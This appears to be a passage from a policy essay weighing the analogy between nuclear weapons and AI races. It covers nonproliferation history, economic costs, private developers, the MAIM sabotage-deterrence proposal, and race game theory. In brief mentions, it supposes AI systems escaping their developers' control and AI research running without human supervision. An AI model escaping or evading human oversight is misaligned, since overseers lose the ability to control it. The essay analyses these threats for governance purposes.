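An analogy can also fail because people misremember the earlier case. Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian version of a 2026 essay from Foreign Affairs, warns that the comparison overstates what nuclear diplomacy achieved. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their bomb programs under heavy American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs because of the cost. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan built bombs anyway. Someone who wants a nonproliferation treaty for AI should first ask how much the nuclear treaty did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

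### How scholars have used the comparison

Hatz found the 43 works in her review by searching two large databases of academic papers, a preprint server and the web, then following up the references. She kept English-language works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and explicitly drew on nuclear history. The works cover the early control of new technologies, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

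She finds that the comparison gives scholars a vocabulary for deterrence and stability, even where the two technologies differ. It also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered handing atomic energy to an international authority. The comparison provides warnings too. In one of the works, the philosopher Toby Ord looks at how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. He concludes that even wartime secrecy would leave rival AI teams close behind the leader, so developers should not count on having time for safety work at the end.

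Hatz's selection rules favored works that find the comparison useful. She left out works that discussed the analogy without studying a nuclear case in enough depth, and a scholar who thinks nuclear history is useless for AI is unlikely to study that history in detail. The review is good evidence that the comparison produces ideas, but weaker evidence that the ideas are right. Most of the works are also about how to govern AI, not whether racing serves a country's interests.

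### The price of doing without AI

The most common objection to the comparison is that a country that builds one warhead fewer gives up only a little deterrence, while a country that does without AI also gives up income, medicines and scientific progress. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) point out in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and that the atom's most important use in world politics is the bomb. They do not consider AI a weapon at all. If they are right, restraint means giving up far more with AI than it did with warheads, and the two governments may be in a deadlock.

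The money involved supports them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion and current investment in AI data centers at over $400 billion. However, investment reflects what companies expect to earn and doesn't measure what a country has gained. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues wrote in OpenAI's paper *AI and International Security* (February 2026) that AI had not yet changed the foundations of any nation's power. They thought either the models were not capable enough or nobody had found the right way to use them.

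Forecasts of AI's economic gains vary widely. In 2023 economists at Goldman Sachs expected AI to add about 7 percent to world output over ten years. A year later the economist Daron Acemoglu expected between 1 and 2 percent for the United States. Both forecasts are old for such a fast-moving field, but the higher one can be used for a rough calculation. Suppose AI would add 7 percent to a country's output, spread evenly over ten years. If the country went without AI for the whole decade, it would end up about 7 percent poorer. If it started six months late, it would be only about 0.35 percent poorer at that point than if it had started on time. The economic benefits are therefore a strong argument against giving up AI but a weak one against a short delay, unless AI makes growth much faster than either forecast assumed. Even a short delay could lead to deaths if it held up a new drug.

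People who favor restraint usually reply that they want to hold back only superintelligence. A country could keep using AI in its hospitals and factories and give up only the extra benefits of superintelligence. This answers the objection only if someone can distinguish superintelligence from the AI that countries would keep using.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, doubt that anyone can separate safe AI from dangerous AI. They argue that a nuclear power plant can run without the processes needed to make a bomb, but the same AI system that helps chemists find new drugs could help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They exaggerate how clear the nuclear line is, since France extracts plutonium from used fuel to run its civilian reactors. But they are right that AI has no obvious equivalent of bomb-grade uranium.

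In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) want to deter "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. They distinguish this from today's research, in which people use AI as an assistant. Drawing the line there would leave the use of AI in medicine and industry alone, but companies could cross it gradually, as researchers approved more and more of what their systems proposed without checking it. So AI's general usefulness is a good reason for a country to build and use ordinary AI, but it does not show that racing to superintelligence is in its interest.

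### Companies as builders

Private companies built many American missiles during the Cold War, but the government was the only buyer, and a program ended when it stopped paying. AI companies sell to the whole economy, so a government cannot stop them by canceling a contract. According to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two.

Restraint is harder to promise with AI than with nuclear weapons because an American president would have to make private companies comply, rather than give orders to his own armed forces. China's leaders can probably stop a Chinese company faster than the president can stop an American one, since he might need Congress to act and the courts to agree. Chinese negotiators would therefore have reason to ask how Washington planned to keep its side of a bargain.

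But governments regulate companies all the time. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space, and Klyman and Piliero think a similar rule for AI would give governments a reason to control their developers. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for instance by using separate hardware. Companies might join to win government business and avoid being shut out of foreign markets. The cartel could make an arms race in military AI less frightening, but it would do little about a superintelligence that a company built for civilian customers.

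Private development also weakens the case for racing. When the Manhattan Project succeeded, the United States had the bomb. If an American company builds superintelligence, the United States will have it only to the extent that its government can control the company.

### Copying and measuring AI

A country needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium to build a bomb, and both are hard to get. Horowitz and Kahn find no equivalent in AI. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have taken them into China, and developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer. Companies also release models to the public. Gibbons quotes the Foreign Affairs essay as saying that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to this.

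Easy copying weakens the case for racing and the case for restraint. A country that races for a monopoly pays for advances its rival can soon use, which makes winning less valuable. But two governments that agree to hold back cannot count on a third country to do the same, so their restraint makes them less safe than it otherwise would. For decisions about release, copying clearly favors caution. President Bush could bring thousands of short-range warheads home from Europe in 1991, but a company cannot take back a model it has released and then found dangerous. If it waits, it can still release the model later.

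AI is also hard to measure. The superpowers could count each other's missiles, but a lead in AI depends on data, code and private computing centers that outsiders cannot see. A government that does not know how far ahead its rival is may assume the worst, as Americans did during the missile gap scare. This makes a needless race more likely and a balanced agreement harder to write.

Still, counting missiles did not reveal how accurate they were or how many warheads each carried. American analysts could not buy a Soviet missile and test it, whereas anyone can download the leading open Chinese models, and Chinese developers learn a great deal from using American ones. Each side is uncertain mainly about the models that the other's companies have not released.

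### Whether AI rivals could reach a stalemate

Once the superpowers were mutually vulnerable, extra warheads added little to their safety. The same may not be true of advances in AI. One difference Klyman and Piliero list between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI's advantages do not level off. Horowitz and Kahn make the related point that even a crude bomb changes a country's position at once, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

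If AI's value keeps rising, each country always has some reason to build more, which makes a race harder to end. But if the value rises gradually, a small lead brings only a small advantage, so winning is less urgent and falling a few months behind is not a disaster. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence could be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting advantage.

As long as progress is gradual, the United States and China do not need an AI version of mutual vulnerability, because their nuclear weapons already make them vulnerable to each other. But AI could undermine that mutual vulnerability. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if, from 2030, AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster. By 2040, scientists would have made a century of progress. The United States plans to build twelve new Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one went on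 its first patrol, detection science would already be 50 years ahead of where planners expected it to be when that submarine retired.

They offer this as an illustration rather than a forecast. The same research might also help to hide submarines, and a navy would have to deploy new kinds of sensors across an ocean before they could find any. But a country that relies on submarines to retaliate would worry long before then. AI could revive the fears of the 1970s just by making hiding places less certain, even if it gave no country a usable first strike.

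### Deterrence through threatened sabotage

Some strategists want to create a new kind of mutual vulnerability in which each country could wreck the other's most dangerous AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI), calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The paper argues that neither side has much reason to make a bid for superintelligence if each knows the other will sabotage it.

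Under MAIM, each country would watch the other's projects and say which activities it would not tolerate, such as intelligence recursion. If the rival went ahead anyway, the country would respond first with covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks, and only as a last resort with physical attacks on data centers. Later, the two governments could add inspections so that they relied less on spies. If this worked, neither country would gain from racing to superintelligence, because the other would not let it finish.

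Under the plan, a country that starts a forbidden AI project loses only the project, whereas a country that starts a nuclear war loses its cities. The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND therefore object that the threat may deter nobody, because a country loses about as much by giving up the project voluntarily as by having it wrecked.

Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 to a country, that the project costs 10, and that a rival's sabotage succeeds with probability *s*. Trying to build it is worth 100(1 − *s*) − 10, and not trying is worth 0, so the threat of sabotage deters the country only if *s* is above 90 percent. If the rival could also inflict a punishment worth 200 whenever it stopped the project, trying would be worth 100(1 − *s*) − 10 − 200*s*, and the threat would deter the country if *s* were above 30 percent.

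Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a country determined to go ahead. That country would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would slow the project down and reveal the country's intentions. In the example, if protection raised the cost from 10 to 30 without making sabotage less likely to succeed, the threshold would fall from 90 to 70 percent. But effective protection would also lower *s*, which could cancel out the benefit.

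David Abecassis has argued that AI research running on its own might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also point out that the victim of sabotage may not know who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply, less convincingly, that this does not matter because a project that keeps failing is unattractive whoever is responsible. Yet they also want early sabotage to act as a warning, which it cannot do if the victim mistakes it for a software bug.

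They argue more convincingly that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. But they also want governments to become more willing to accept sabotage as self-defense, which could lead to more attacks based on mistaken intelligence.

MAIM also reverses a basic rule of nuclear strategy. Protecting missiles made both sides safer, but under MAIM a country that protects its data centers appears to be preparing a bid for dominance. A government that fully follows MAIM therefore can't also fully follow Frelinger and Mueller's advice to build an AI industry that could survive an attack. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if protection improved until spies and hackers could no longer stop a project, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

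Finally, deterrence requires an adversary that responds to threats. *We're all going to die?*, a blog post by a political scientist, observes that states are easier to deter than terrorist groups and asks whether AI can be deterred at all. MAIM might persuade a government not to build a dangerous system, but it offers no obvious way to restrain a system that has already escaped its developers' control.

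### A race that nobody can afford to lose

An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that artificial general intelligence removes deterrence altogether. The advantage of being first would be so great and lasting that each country would rather launch an unsafe system than let its rival go first. In this situation, which the essay calls the "suicide region," leaders in Washington and Beijing both know that the technology might destroy them, but each fears the other's victory more.

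The essay is right that fear of total defeat can make a very dangerous race look sensible. Suppose racing brings a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, and a country scores victory as 1 and both defeat and catastrophe as 0. If two equal countries race, each has a 25 percent chance of winning, so racing is worth 0.25. Holding back while the other races is worth 0, so each country does better by racing if it expects the other to race.

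But the essay goes too far in calling it rational to ignore the danger because the whole world shares it. A catastrophe that would destroy a country is no less dangerous to it because others would be destroyed too. In the example, racing alone against a rival that holds back is worth 0.5. If a shared halt that leaves both countries independent is worth 0.6, each prefers the halt. The situation is then a trust dilemma, and a reliable agreement would serve both. The essay's argument also depends on the winner gaining total supremacy, which Fearon's argument about nuclear retaliation gives good reason to doubt.

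Kluth argues in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* that relations between the superpowers became more stable because they faced each other repeatedly and learned to cooperate. The AI race reminds him more of the game of Chicken, in which a player gives way because losing is better than crashing. But leaders who believe that losing the AI race would be as bad as a catastrophe have no such reason to give way, so exaggerating what the winner would gain makes the race more dangerous.

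### Whether a faster race could be safer

Sarah Kreps thinks speeding up the AI competition may make it safer. In her chapter in Kreps and colleagues, she blames the crises of the early Cold War on the two governments' uncertainty about each other. She expects the years before artificial general intelligence to be dangerous for the same reason, and wants to shorten them. Her plan requires enough openness for each government to follow the other's progress, for example through published test results and the amount of computing power developers use.

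Kreps also expects the technology to help leaders avoid misunderstandings by simulating how a rival might interpret a blockade or sanctions. She admits that a country that reveals its progress while its rival hides could lose out, which she calls a genuine prisoner's dilemma. She proposes that countries open up in small steps that each side can check. She also wants armed forces to test these systems early, so they have procedures ready when the systems make mistakes.

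Most of the benefits she describes come from openness rather than speed. Governments could publish the same test results while moving more slowly. Her case for hurrying also depends on shortening a long wait, and she assumes that full artificial general intelligence is 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher writing in the same collection, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, which would leave little waiting to avoid.

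Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. He writes that companies used to hold back some finished models for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers a few days or weeks. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed weaker safeguards if competitors weakened theirs. Even good simulations could make a crisis worse if they encouraged leaders to act sooner. At the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable in February 2026, one panelist argued that the slowness of human diplomacy can calm a nuclear crisis.

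### Electricity, nuclear winter and the Moon

People who reject the nuclear comparison often compare AI to electricity instead. Pruet and colleagues argue that general-purpose technologies have often done more than particular weapons to shift power between countries. The benefits of such technologies take time to appear. Factory owners at first just replaced a central steam engine with electric motors, and they gained much more once they redesigned their factories. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, similarly told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the armed forces depends mainly on "the assimilation process."

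If AI is like electricity, a country should worry less about being first and more about using AI well. China's plans to spread AI through its industry would then matter more than a lead of six to nine months. But being far behind can still be disastrous. The marine chronometer, a clock that let sailors work out their longitude, was made for trade, but it also helped European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. If the comparison with electricity holds, a country would be unwise to go without AI for decades, but would have little reason to cut corners to gain a few months.

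Chakravorti (2026), writing in Foreign Policy, rejects electricity and the Industrial Revolution as models for AI in favor of nuclear weapons, because AI puts whole systems at risk and existing institutions are weak. This disagreement is partly about different questions, since electricity may be the better guide to where AI's benefits will come from and nuclear weapons the better guide to its dangers.

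*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford, suggests comparing AI to nuclear winter instead of nuclear war. Nuclear winter is the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, which could ruin harvests even in a country that attacked without being hit back. If AI's harms spread similarly, through shared software and financial systems, the winner of a race could not keep them out. *We're all going to die?* describes the work of the late political scientist Nathan Sears, who used the term "survival interdependence" for a related condition in which each state's survival increasingly depends on what other states do, whether or not it realizes this. A rival's restraint is then worth securing, even if that requires some restraint in return.

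The space race, the Trump administration's favorite precedent, had a clear end point. The United States spent about $26 billion on the Apollo program, landed on the Moon in 1969 and ended the landings in 1972. The Soviet Union lost that race but still reached nuclear parity at about the same time. Hatz cites research by Joslyn Barnhart, who stresses the role of prestige in the space race and suggests it may also drive the rivalry over AI. Prestige can serve the national interest by impressing allies, but it would not justify a serious risk of catastrophe.

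The space race also shows that rivals can compete in one activity while banning another. In 1967, two years before the Moon landing, both superpowers signed the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids putting nuclear weapons in orbit. The ban was easier to agree on because neither had much use for nuclear weapons there. An AI agreement could leave most of the competition alone and ban only AI research without human supervision. But companies and governments that expect such research to put them ahead would be much less willing to give it up.
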